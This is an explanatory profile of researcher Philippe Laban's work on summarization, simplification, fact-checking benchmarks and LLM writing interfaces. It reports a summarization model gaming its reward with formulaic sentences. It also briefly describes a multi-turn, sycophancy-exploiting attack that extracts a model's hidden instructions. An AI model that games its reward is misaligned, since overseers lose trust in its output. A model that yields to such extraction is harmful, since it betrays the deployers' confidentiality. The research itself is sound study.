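# Philippe Laban: career and research at Berkeley, Salesforce and Microsoft

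## Education, posts and collaborators

Philippe Laban is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York who studies how language models summarize, simplify, check and edit text. He also builds and tests interfaces for reading and writing with these models. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, and worked at Salesforce Research before joining Microsoft. His recent papers interest people outside his specialty because they test models as people use them at work, over many messages or edits, which can reveal problems that a single question and answer could hide. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning, gave one of its two Outstanding Paper awards to his study of how models get lost in long conversations. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the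 award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) valued the study for measuring the mismatch between how developers train models, largely on single exchanges, and how people use them, in long conversations. The same month, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reported that even the strongest models tested damaged about a quarter of a document's content over a long series of edits.

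Laban describes his work as roughly 70% natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with analysing and producing human language, and 30% human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in reply to instructions. Summarization means writing a short text that covers the main points of a longer one, while text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

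### Georgia Tech, Berkeley and three summers in industry

Laban's dissertation, *Unsupervised Text Generation and its Application to News Interfaces* (2021), is the best first-hand source on his early career. It opens with acknowledgments and a note on who did what. Laban thanks Mary Ann Weitnauer, Van Nguyen and Evans Harrell for mentoring him in his first research, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He mentions no degree from there, and his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Philippe Laban*, lists only the Berkeley doctorate, so these sources don't establish whether he graduated from Georgia Tech.

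Laban says he spent five years at Berkeley, so he arrived around 2016. He had a desk in the Berkeley Institute of Design and belonged to both Marti Hearst's and John Canny's labs. Canny's group worked on topics ranging from self-driving cars to proteins, and Laban says he was often out of his depth there. Hearst and Canny co-chaired his dissertation committee, which also included Laurent El Ghaoui and David Bamman.

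Laban credits his adviser Canny with pushing him towards larger problems, and recalls him posing one of them as "what would it look like to train a summarization model without any examples?" He credits Hearst, his other adviser, with shaping him as a researcher, backing his ideas, disagreeing with them when necessary, and spending many hours reviewing the work. Laban's publications begin in 2017 with newsLens, a system for following long news stories, for which El Ghaoui's earlier StatNews project was an inspiration.

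In a note on authorship, Laban writes that he was first author of every published paper in his dissertation, wrote the code for all the projects, and led the experiments and the studies with human participants. He says his advisers helped to conceive, frame and describe the work. This is his own account, but it fits the order of names on the papers.

Laban mentored undergraduates almost from his first semester, and he thanks eleven by name for their help on newsLens and the projects that grew out of it. Four of them, Lucas Bandarkar, Luke Dai, Elicia Ye and Srujay Korlakunta, later co-authored published papers with him.

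Early in his doctorate, in the summer of 2017, Laban interned at Bloomberg with David Rosenberg, Gary Kazantsev and Konstantine Arkoudas. They shipped a small piece of code to the Terminal, which Bloomberg's customers use to get financial data and news. He returned in the summer of 2019 to work with Anju Kambadur, Ivo Dagan and Andrew Hsi. Part of the work on the Summary Loop, which answered Canny's question, dates from that second internship. The method trains a summarizer without example summaries, and Hsi became a co-author. Laban counts the work begun that summer among the things he is proudest of.

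Laban's recorded work with Microsoft began while he was still a student. He spent a year working with Tobias Schnabel and Paul Bennett of Microsoft Research through the BAIR Commons, a programme run by Berkeley's artificial intelligence lab to start joint projects between academics and companies. Two chapters of his dissertation came out of that year. Keep it Simple is a method for training a text simplifier, and SummaC detects summaries that contradict or go beyond their source. Dipendra Misra and Hal Daumé III hosted him at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2020. He recalls an internship that "suddenly turned remote", presumably this one.

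The page *Philippe Laban* in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, listed no joint paper from Laban's stay with Misra and Daumé as of 11 November 2025. His collaboration with Schnabel lasted much longer, since the two later became colleagues.

### Salesforce Research and Microsoft Research

Laban submitted the dissertation in autumn 2021 and then joined Salesforce Research, the business software company's research arm, in New York. He most likely arrived by May 2022, the date of the earliest preprints that dblp lists with his Salesforce colleagues. His title was Research Scientist, according to his speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks.

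Laban's move to Microsoft is harder to date. His speaker page, which still gives the Salesforce post, includes talks on papers from the summer of 2023, so he had probably not left by then. The conference version of the award-winning *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) lists Laban and Jennifer Neville at Microsoft Research, and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou at Salesforce Research. The preprint came out in May 2025, so the safe range for the move is mid-2023 to about May 2025.

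The later part of that range looks likelier, because Laban released seven preprints in 2024 with Chien-Sheng Wu, his closest colleague at Salesforce. But co-authorship is weak evidence of employment. Papers take months to finish, people continue projects after changing jobs, and Laban and Wu were still publishing together in September 2025.

As of 28 July 2026, Microsoft Research listed Laban as a Senior Researcher in its AI Interaction and Learning group, working from New York. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) also lists his affiliation as Microsoft. The group still existed in late November 2026, but its online description then named no members. The latest record of his title and group is therefore from July, and nothing points to a change by December.

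The group belongs to Microsoft's lab in Redmond. Microsoft Research's page *AI Interaction and Learning*, which dates from 2008 and was last edited in December 2025, lists ten members, including Laban, Neville and Schnabel. At the time of that edit, the group described two lines of work, measuring how people use AI assistants at scale and improving the assistants from traces of that use. By November 2026, Microsoft Research had reorganized the description into three areas, one of which was simulating users and long tasks. Laban, Neville and Schnabel had by then published several papers on such simulations. Outsiders can't tell whether the papers changed the group's agenda or followed it.

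### What he made, and with whom

dblp lists 45 papers by Laban up to 11 November 2025, excluding the dissertation and counting a preprint and its published version as one. Wu co-wrote 28 of them and Caiming Xiong, also at Salesforce, co-wrote 19. Hearst co-wrote nine, Canny and Tuhin Chakrabarty three each, and Neville and Schnabel two each. The document-editing study of April 2026 brings Neville's and Schnabel's totals to three each.

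Laban is first author of all nine papers he wrote with Hearst, his doctoral adviser. Eight date from his doctorate. They include newsLens, a news chatbot and an automatic news podcast, the last two with Canny, who also co-authored the Summary Loop. Others are more technical, such as a paper on whether models can tell a coherent text from one with its sentences shuffled. Laban and Hearst kept working together for at least two years after the doctorate. Their ninth paper, *Beyond the Chat*, written with Xiong and Wu, appeared as a preprint in September 2023, when Laban was probably at Salesforce. It presents an interface for editing text with an LLM in which the writer can verify the model's suggestions.

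At Salesforce, Laban became one member of a large team, and his research covered more subjects as a result. He is first author of only nine of his 28 papers with Wu, who is listed last on 19 of them, the position NLP papers usually give the senior researcher. With Wu and Xiong he worked on automatic question generation for teachers who write quizzes, tools that show how news outlets differ in covering the same event, a collection of simplified Wikipedia pages, and several tests of whether models get facts right. He also wrote the report on XGen-7B, an LLM that Salesforce trained itself, with 24 others, including Hayashi and Zhou, two of his three co-authors on the later conversation paper.

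Some of the Salesforce work related directly to the company's business. *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of nine customer service tasks, developed with advice from customer relations professionals. It contains 16 kinds of business record, such as accounts, orders and support cases, linked as they would be in a real company. LLM agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, completed fewer than 58% of the tasks when they alternated between written reasoning and actions. They completed fewer than 65% even with functions they could call directly. These figures are for models from 2024 and do not measure current ones.

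A security paper from the same period is more relevant to what Laban did next. In *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) studied attempts to make a model reveal a company's hidden instructions. They tested ten models in four subject areas. Their attack used more than one message and exploited sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. The average success rate rose from 17.7% to 86.2%. They had thus found, a year before the conversation paper, that a model's behaviour in one exchange was a poor guide to its behaviour in the next. Xiong is listed on the preprint but not on the published version, so counting the preprint would give Xiong 20 joint papers with Laban.

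The three papers with Chakrabarty, all co-authored by Wu, concern the quality of machine writing. *Art or Artifice?* examines whether LLMs are creative. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* examines whether editing can remove the habits that mark a text as machine-made. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* uses such edits to build a reward, which is a score for text that a model is trained to increase. The first two appeared at CHI, the leading conference in HCI. The preprints run from September 2023 to April 2025, so the series may well have continued after Laban left Salesforce.

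With Neville, a research manager at Microsoft who also holds a chair at Purdue University, Laban turned to studying users. Their first joint paper was the conversation study, in which a program plays a person who reveals a request bit by bit. In October 2025 they followed it with *Flipping the Dialogue*, written with Tarek Naous and Wei Xu, for which they trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. Schnabel joined the two for the document-editing study, five years after *Keep it Simple*. The May 2026 preprint by Mehri and colleagues, which Neville did not co-author, measured how far simulated users' behaviour departs from that of real people. This matters for the other papers because conversations with unrealistic simulated users may reveal little about conversations with real ones.

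Laban's research subjects have changed more than his purpose. In 2021 he wanted evidence that automatic text generation, as it became more fluent and consistent, could help people stay informed about complicated news. He tested his prototypes with readers even though the software still made factual mistakes that he thought unacceptable in a finished product. The aim in his Microsoft Research profile is broader and no longer mentions news. He wants to build reading and writing interfaces with LLMs, and through them to understand how to give people more power over the text they read and write. Factual accuracy is still central to this aim. He expects language technology to transform both reading and writing, and sees text simplification as one of the reading tools that could help do this.

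## Automatic measures of summaries, simplifications and facts

Researchers who train or compare text generators need a score that a program can compute many thousands of times. In 2020 they usually compared a machine's summary with one that a person had written for the same article. ROUGE, the standard measure, counts the words and phrases the two have in common. This method requires many human-written summaries, and it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. In his early work, Laban looked for scores that need only the original document.

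### Training without examples

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021; first appeared at a conference in 2020) uses a fill-in-the-blanks test to measure coverage, or how much of an article's main content its summary contains. A program blanks out every occurrence of the 15 words most characteristic of the article, meaning words that are frequent there but rare in other articles. A language model then reads the summary alongside the blanked article and guesses the missing words. It should guess more of them correctly if the summary contains the main points.

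The coverage model could fill in 33% of the blanks correctly from the surrounding text alone, so Laban and his co-authors subtract this baseline from every score. With human summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with summaries, it filled in 73% correctly, which gives a coverage score of about 0.39. To train the model, the team used the first 50 words of each article in place of a summary.

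A second language model scores fluency from 0 to 1, according to how probable it finds the summary's wording, and a word limit keeps the summary short. The reward that training pushes the summarizer to increase is then

reward = 5 × coverage + fluency

with 2 points off for certain kinds of bad writing. The team added these penalties because the summarizer kept finding shortcuts. At one stage it wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filled in with names and keywords from the article. Other penalties apply to repeated phrases and unfinished sentences.

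Training used reinforcement learning. For each article, the summarizer wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable next word, and another by drawing each word at random according to its probability. If the random summary earned the higher reward, training made the summarizer more likely to produce it. Otherwise, training made it less likely to do so.

On the CNN/Daily Mail test, the Summary Loop scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The best earlier method that learned without example summaries scored 35.2, and systems trained on examples scored between 36.4 and 44.1. However, copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3. This baseline is hard to beat because news writers put the main points first and the three sentences averaged 84 words, against 47 for the Summary Loop. Still, ROUGE alone gives little reason to prefer the trained summarizer to copying.

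The machine's summaries also scored slightly higher than the human ones on both parts of the reward, with 0.404 against 0.392 for coverage and 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency. This is weak evidence of good writing, because the system was trained to maximize these two scores. When Laban checked 200 of the summaries by hand, without knowing which system had written them, he found inaccuracies in 24% and ungrammatical sentences in 18%. An older system had rates of 11% and 7%, but it copied 25 words at a time on average, against about 8 for the Summary Loop. Rewording creates more chances to get a fact wrong, and neither part of the reward checks facts. Laban and colleagues suggested adding a fact-checking model.

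### Keep it Simple and its readers

A simplified text, unlike a summary, should keep nearly everything in the original. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, reused the fill-in-the-blanks test to measure what they call salience, but blanked out about 40% of the words instead of a few keywords. To measure simplicity, they combined a readability formula, which estimates the school grade a text suits, with the frequency of the words that the model swapped in. "Strong", for instance, is more common than "vigorous". The target readability score depends on the original, so a text that is already easy needs little change.

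They again scored fluency with a language model, and added a second model that learned during training to distinguish the simplifier's output from real news. A generator can learn to exploit flaws in a fixed scorer, for example by changing the capitalization. In the Summary Loop, the scoring models had stayed frozen for fear that they and the summarizer would jointly learn to produce high scores without good summaries.

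The new reward multiplies the scores, each between 0 and 1, whereas the Summary Loop added them. A text that fails badly on one property therefore can't make up for it by scoring well on another. The reward drops to zero if the text is far too short or too long, or if it contains a name that isn't in the original.

Keep it Simple also changed the training method. In the older method, the model had almost nothing to learn from when its two summaries earned nearly the same reward, which could happen with 30% of the training texts. Keep it Simple generates eight candidates and compares each one's reward with the mean. For example, if three candidates earned rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.5. Training would make the third text more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to their distance from the mean. In the team's experiments, average rewards rose and varied less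 between training runs as the number of candidates grew.

Keep it Simple's main automatic result is a SARI score of 70.9 out of 100 on 500 news paragraphs. SARI compares a simplification with the original and a human simplification, and measures how well it keeps, deletes and adds words. The paper's summary reports a lead of more than 4 points over strong systems trained on examples. The lead over the best known of these, ACCESS, was 4.3 points in its default setting (66.6), but 3.5 points when ACCESS was set to shorten texts about as much as human editors do. Keep it Simple scored 3.2 points higher than an earlier system that also learned without examples.

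An experiment in the paper's appendix casts more doubt on SARI. A version of the model trained without the fluency reward produced strings of broken phrases but scored 71.8, higher than the full model. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals a limitation of the automatic measures, and it explains why they then tested the texts with readers.

In December 2020, Laban's team recruited readers through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each reader saw four news stories of about 200 words and answered five multiple-choice questions on each, resubmitting until every answer was right. The stories came in five versions: the original, a simplification by professional editors, and the output of three systems, including Keep it Simple. After removing people who had guessed their way through, the team had 244 results. Readers took an average of 174 seconds with the originals, 163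 with the professional simplifications and 143 with Keep it Simple, 18% less time than with the originals. Keep it Simple's readers needed about as many attempts as readers of the originals.

It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from simpler language. The Keep it Simple texts were 13% shorter than the originals. When the team adjusted for length, the speed-up shrank to about 6%, while the professional versions, which were longer than the originals, had a larger speed-up of 15%. The adjustment assumes that time rises in proportion to length, but the two were only weakly related in the data, so it probably corrects too much.

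The result also depends heavily on one article, about an iceberg, for which average time fell from 208 to 119 seconds, with only 12 to 14 readers per version. Across the other three articles, the saving would be about 7%. For one of them, on library camps, readers of the simplified text were slightly slower. That text also changed the statement that 54 camps "were held virtually" to "were held mostly", a kind of error the reward couldn't catch.

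### SummaC: checking a summary against its source

Both methods therefore lacked a good test of factual consistency, meaning whether the source document supports everything in the generated text. An accurate summary can still be inconsistent if it adds a correct fact that isn't in the source.

An obvious tool was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. NLI models were already close to human performance on NLI tests, but when researchers tried one on summaries, it was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced much of the problem to input length. The models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but researchers had been giving them whole articles.

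SummaC splits both texts into sentences and has the NLI model score every pair. Suppose a short article has three sentences:

- D1: The council approved a new bridge on Monday.
- D2: Construction will cost $40 million.
- D3: Work begins next spring.

A summary of it also has three:

- S1: The council has approved a bridge.
- S2: The bridge will cost $40 million.
- S3: The bridge will open next spring.

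The third summary sentence is wrong, because spring is when work begins. The NLI model might give these probabilities that each article sentence entails each summary sentence (the example and its numbers are invented):

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| D2 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| D3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Best support | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The simplest version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, since a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the article. It then averages these numbers, which gives 0.65 here. Without the false sentence, the average would be 0.925. The columns also show which summary sentence lacks support, which a single score for the whole text can't do.

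A whole-document score can hide such an error because most of the summary matches the article. In one example from the paper, the NLI model gave a summary a 91% chance of following from its article, although no sentence in the article scored above 4% for supporting the summary's last sentence. When scored sentence by sentence, the summary got 0.67.

A more elaborate version replaces the highest score in a column with the output of a small trained component that uses the distribution of all the column's scores. This makes it less sensitive to a single outlier. The component has only 50 parameters, and the team trained it on 10,000 examples with artificial errors.

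To test both versions, Laban and colleagues combined six existing datasets of news summaries that people had checked for consistency. The share of consistent summaries ranged from hardly any in some datasets to nearly all in others, so the team used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, on which guessing scores 50%. The simple version scored 72.1% and the trained one 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the article and the summary. SummaC was also nearly 20 times faster, though the earlier method remained better on one of the six datasets.

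The benefit of splitting depended on the NLI model. With a model trained on one common dataset, the simple version rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentences. With the stronger model behind the headline results, it scored 72.1% either way. Poor scoring of whole documents was thus a weakness of particular NLI models that better training data could largely fix. Splitting can also cause errors, since a summary sentence may combine facts from two places in the article, neither of which supports it alone. Comparing summary sentences with blocks of two article sentences did slightly better, at 74.7%.

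### SummEdits: small edits with known effects

The six datasets relied on people to read a long article and judge whether a summary was consistent with it, and people often disagree about this. At Salesforce, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) showed in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* how unreliable such labels could be. They examined 101 summaries that an existing benchmark labeled consistent but OpenAI's GPT-4 had classified as inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error. At least 6% of the benchmark's labels were therefore wrong, so a model's correct answer could be scored as a mistake.

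Their replacement, SummEdits, makes the judgment easier for people. An annotator first checks that a summary is well written and consistent with its document. An LLM then produces many slightly edited versions, some with the same meaning and some with a changed fact. In a summary about training data, for example, "limited" might become "abundant". The same annotator, who already knows the document, marks each edit as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the team discards the borderline ones.

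The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten kinds of text, including news, US bills, Shakespeare scenes and sales calls. Annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding each new kind of text cost about $300, roughly a twentieth of the estimated cost by the older approach.

GPT-4 had the highest balanced accuracy, 82.4%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 71.3%. SummaC, Laban's own method from two years earlier, scored 58.8%. Estimated human performance was 90.9%, but people had an advantage because they had read and approved the original summary before judging its edits. When GPT-4 also received the original summary, it scored 88.9%, so a fairer estimate of its gap with people is probably about 2 points rather than 8.5.

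A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. The team had annotators check more than 3,600 explanations that 16 LLMs gave on an older test with simple artificial errors. Only three models explained the error correctly more than half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave better verdicts than Anthropic's Claude 1.3 but little more than half as many correct explanations.

Laban and colleagues note two further limits of SummEdits. A single LLM wrote all the edits, which may favour similar models. Because the errors are artificial, SummEdits can measure how well a model detects errors but not how often it makes them in its own summaries.

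These scores are now out of date. In the copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project's results table was last updated in December 2023 with Google's Gemini Pro at 75.5%, and GPT-4 still led. Researchers have since reused the data for other purposes. *PrefixNLI* (2025) turned it into a test of whether a checker can spot an error before a sentence is finished, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) used 100 of its news summaries to test automatic correction.

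More recent evidence from a related task suggests that artificial errors are easier to find than real ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 147 errors that publications had later corrected. The model scored 10.6 out of 100 at identifying the faulty sentences, far below its results on artificial errors. Finding real errors can require background knowledge that no source document supplies, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would do on SummEdits.

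### Summary of a Haystack: coverage and citations at length

By 2024, LLMs could read hundreds of thousands of words at once. The popular test of this ability, which hides one fact (the needle) in a long text and asks the model to find it, had become too easy. For *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), Laban, Fabbri and colleagues wanted a test that required a model to gather many facts and cite the source of each.

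They built the documents starting from the answers. For a topic such as three students preparing for an exam, an LLM first listed subtopics, then specific facts under each one. It then wrote about 100 documents, each containing a selection of those facts, so that every fact appeared in at least five. The team therefore knew what a good summary should contain and which documents it should cite, without anyone writing a model answer. The benchmark has ten such haystacks, half conversations and half news, with 92 questions in all. The haystacks average 93,000 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads).

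A system answers each question with bullet points and citations. Each expected fact earns 100 points for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage and 0 if it is missing. The citation score combines the share of cited documents that are right with the share of right documents that the system cites. The joint score multiplies each fact's coverage by its citation score, then averages the results. In one of the paper's examples, a summary fully covered a study tip that appeared in five documents, but it cited only one of them, along with a wrong one. Its citation score for that tip was 29, so its joint score for the tip was also 29.

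When the models read whole haystacks, GPT-4o had a joint score of 11.4, Claude 3 Opus 18.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 37.8. Most models did better when a search system first picked out the documents that seemed relevant. Even with a perfect selection, which no real search system could guarantee, the best score was 44.6, below the estimated human level of 56.1.

That estimate comes from two people who wrote ten summaries between them in two-hour sessions. They too saw only the relevant documents, so nobody knows how people would do with a whole haystack. Laban and colleagues expected that people could do better with more time and warned against treating the figure as a ceiling. Given the same documents, people cited sources better than any of the ten models, but three models covered more of the expected facts.

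Placing the relevant documents last raised GPT-4o's score from 11.4 to 24.1, although the content was the same. Real collections may be harder, because their documents refer to one another and change over time, while the test documents were written independently. The systems were also told how many points to make, which a real user often couldn't specify.

GPT-4o also scored coverage. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 with human ones, close to the 0.77 between different people, and scoring 200 summaries cost about $7 instead of $325. The team found no sign that it favoured its own family of models. Using an LLM as a judge still carries risks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) later used Laban's SummaC benchmark to study how such judges contradict their own earlier ratings.

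Most results from other long-text tests of newer models fit the same pattern. *Context Rot*, a report by Chroma, which sells search tools for AI systems, found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) measured the decline on questions placed among distracting documents. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 70 points with no distractors to 61 at 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 68 to 33.

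By September 2026, the strongest models no longer had trouble finding hidden items in a long text. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports a perfect 100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a retrieval test, but 12 on answering with citations and 15 on summarizing long documents. The tests use different scales, and strict scoring may partly explain the low scores, so these figures don't show how much worse the model is at summarizing than at retrieval.

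## Studies with news readers and writers

Besides devising automatic measures, Laban built prototypes and had people try them, first for reading news and later for editing text.

### Following a news story

The news prototypes all draw on newsLens, which groups articles about the same long-running story. Laban writes in the dissertation that the collection had grown to about seven million English articles. The chapter on the method covers an earlier set of four million articles from 20 news sources, which newsLens grouped into more than 80,000 stories.

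newsLens picks out each article's characteristic keywords. It links two articles if they appeared within a few days of each other and share at least four keywords, and then looks for densely linked groups. This keeps a stray link from merging separate stories. In one week's data, a single link joined the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, to those in Hong Kong, and newsLens still told them apart. It repeats the process over overlapping periods, so a story continues as long as new articles join it. If coverage stops for months, as it did for a missing Malaysian airliner, newsLens can reconnect the parts by their keywords.

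Laban set strict thresholds to avoid wrong links, so only about 10% of articles were placed in a story. Requiring three shared keywords would have doubled that share, but he expected it to cause more mistakes. He didn't measure how accurate the groups were, and he didn't ask readers to try the timelines that displayed them. He later decided that such rich displays take too much training for casual readers, and turned to interfaces that use ordinary language.

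The first was a chatbot that gives each story its own chatroom. The reader sees short messages about recent events and can type a question or click one of three suggested questions. The chatbot replies with a paragraph from a news article and puts the answer in bold. The suggestions come from one model that writes many questions about the story and another that checks which paragraphs answer each one. Two paragraphs that answer the same questions count as repetition, even if their wording differs. The chatbot skips paragraphs that answer nothing new and suggests questions that the conversation hasn't covered.

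Laban tested the suggestions with 56 people from Mechanical Turk, who each used the chatbot for eight minutes. He randomly assigned 18 to see the most informative questions, 16 to see a random choice of the remaining questions, and 22 to see no suggestions. Conversations averaged 24.9 messages per chatroom with informative questions, 15.3 with random ones and 8.1 with none. Both kinds of suggestion led to significantly more messages than no suggestions, but the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that suggesting questions helps than that Laban's method of choosing them does.

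A longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean deeper reading, either, because clicking a suggested question is easier than typing one, and each click adds messages. The chatbot had also prepared its answers to the suggested questions, so readers who got suggestions waited less than two seconds for an answer on average, against 4.5 seconds for the others. Unlike the reader test for Keep it Simple, this study didn't measure what readers had understood. *What's The Latest?* (2021), the conference paper on the chatbot, makes the narrower claim that readers managed to hold conversations of several turns about the news, and the data support it.

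NewsPod turns the same kind of material into a podcast. One synthetic voice reads a summary, a second asks questions that the first answers, and a third reads a quotation. In the first of two studies, 61 people each chose five news topics and heard them in one of four versions:

| Version | Interest (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Would use it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of one article, read aloud | 3.55 | 4.10 | 63% |
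| Automatic, random questions | 3.19 | 3.32 | 47% |
| Automatic, selected questions | 3.60 | 4.15 | 80% |
| Questions and answers written by hand | 4.03 | 4.48 | 87% |

*NewsPod* (Laban, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants preferred the system to a baseline. The ratings support this only for the handwritten version, which scored significantly higher than all the others. The automatic version scored about the same as the plain article, and its lead in the last column amounts to 12 of 15 people against 10 of 16. The handwritten version's success may be due to better writing as much as to the question format, since a researcher with a background in journalism wrote it and could draw on several articles.

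The second study, with about 40 listeners, tested whether people would ask questions of their own. When the podcast paused to invite questions, 85% of listeners asked at least one, compared with 55% when it didn't pause. Most of the additional questions were clicks on suggested ones, which rose from 1.5 to 3.2 per listener. Typed questions rose only from 0.9 to 1.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

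Listeners rated 79% of the answers to suggested questions as good, but 76% of the answers to questions they typed themselves as irrelevant or confusing. NewsPod could answer only by extracting text from a source article, and 36% of the typed questions were about the kind of specific detail that can be extracted this way. Others were about how people had reacted to an event, for example, or what would happen next.

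Laban concludes from this work that imperfect systems frustrate users but can still make them curious and lead them deeper into a story. The ratings clearly show the frustration. He also suspected that bad answers discouraged further questions, because listeners were satisfied with only 57% of the answers to their last question. But the other figures imply a satisfaction rate of roughly 60% for all answers, so the last ones were hardly worse.

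The evidence for depth is that people asked more questions in sessions of a few minutes. Laban acknowledges that novelty affects such short tests, and has proposed that people use the systems daily for, say, two weeks. That would be a much better test of whether the curiosity lasts.

### Editing with a language model

At Salesforce, Laban moved from studying readers to studying writers. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 64 professional workers. Most of those who edited with a chatbot added its changes to their own draft by hand, so they had to find every difference between the two versions. About 17% said they copied the chatbot's entire version.

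The team's own editor, InkSync, prompts the model for a list of small edits instead of a new draft. Each edit contains the exact words to replace, the new words, and a label for whether the change adds information. InkSync discards any edit whose original words aren't in the draft. It underlines the others in the document and shows the proposed deletions and insertions. The writer then accepts or dismisses each edit. Writers can request edits in a chat, comment on a passage or ask for alternative phrasings. They can also switch on "markers", which check for faults such as typos or informal wording.

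InkSync helps writers catch factual errors by using GPT-4 to label whether each edit adds information to the draft. A model can usually detect whether a claim was already in the draft, even if it can't judge whether the claim is true. When Laban and colleagues checked 200 edits by hand, they agreed with GPT-4's label 97.5% of the time. If an edit adds information, InkSync warns the writer and offers search queries for checking the addition. An audit view later highlights all the text that came from the model, so the writer or a colleague can check it again.

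In the first study, 52 workers adapted sales emails for a fictional travel agency, each using three of six interfaces for five minutes apiece. Emails edited with the full InkSync had 5.2 typos and informal phrases left on average, compared with 12.9 for those edited by hand and 12.8 for those edited with an ordinary chat window. Most of this gain came from the markers, which brought the figure down to 7.0 on their own. Workers were faster when they could accept edits directly from the chat than with ordinary chat, but their emails weren't significantly better.

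People who got help from a model through chat or comments added more travel tips to their emails, but a larger share of those tips also appeared in other people's emails. Major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational interface, compared with 6% of the others.

The second study tested the warnings with 35 workers. To ensure there were errors to catch, the team had the model alternate between normal replies and replies containing subtle falsehoods. Participants kept out 23.4% of the false edits without warnings and 43.5% with warnings and search queries. When a participant also audited the finished email, the share kept out or caught reached 73%.

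With the warnings, participants accepted 1.7 false edits per email, down from 2.3 without them, a drop of about a quarter. In their introduction, Laban and colleagues give the drop as 44%, but that is the share of false edits that participants kept out when they had the warnings. Some of the drop may be due to practice or growing suspicion, since participants seem to have done the task without warnings first. Even with the warnings, they accepted more than half of the false edits, a sobering result for an interface designed to make people check. In the delegated editing that Laban studied later, nobody checks the individual changes.

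### Professional writers and model prose

The InkSync studies counted errors and travel tips, which are weak measures of how well a text is written. Chakrabarty led two studies of writing quality, with Laban as second author.

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would measure creativity in a short story. The team condensed the replies into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a meaning beneath the surface. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the magazine's stories, and these were expanded to a similar length. Three experts judged each story.

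The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The gap was especially wide on hidden meaning, where the magazine's stories passed 88.9% of the time and no model's stories passed more than 11.1% of the time. Experts often disagreed about a single test, but their totals for a story correlated at 0.69, so the overall ranking is fairly reliable. When the models applied the tests themselves, their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'.

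This is a very demanding comparison, because the magazine had selected its stories from the work of accomplished authors, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, and the study had no stories by amateurs. The models also worked from a summary of someone else's plot and had to lengthen their drafts repeatedly to match the length of the originals, which may have encouraged padding. The results show how far the 2023 models were from the best published fiction, but not how they compared with most people who write.

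The second study, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), examined what was wrong with model prose and whether editing could fix it. The researchers hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and literary non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and assigned them to seven types of fault, including clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition.

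In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The edited version replaces this stock description with the detail that the narrator and her father have been having dinner there since her mother died, which gives the scene a purpose.

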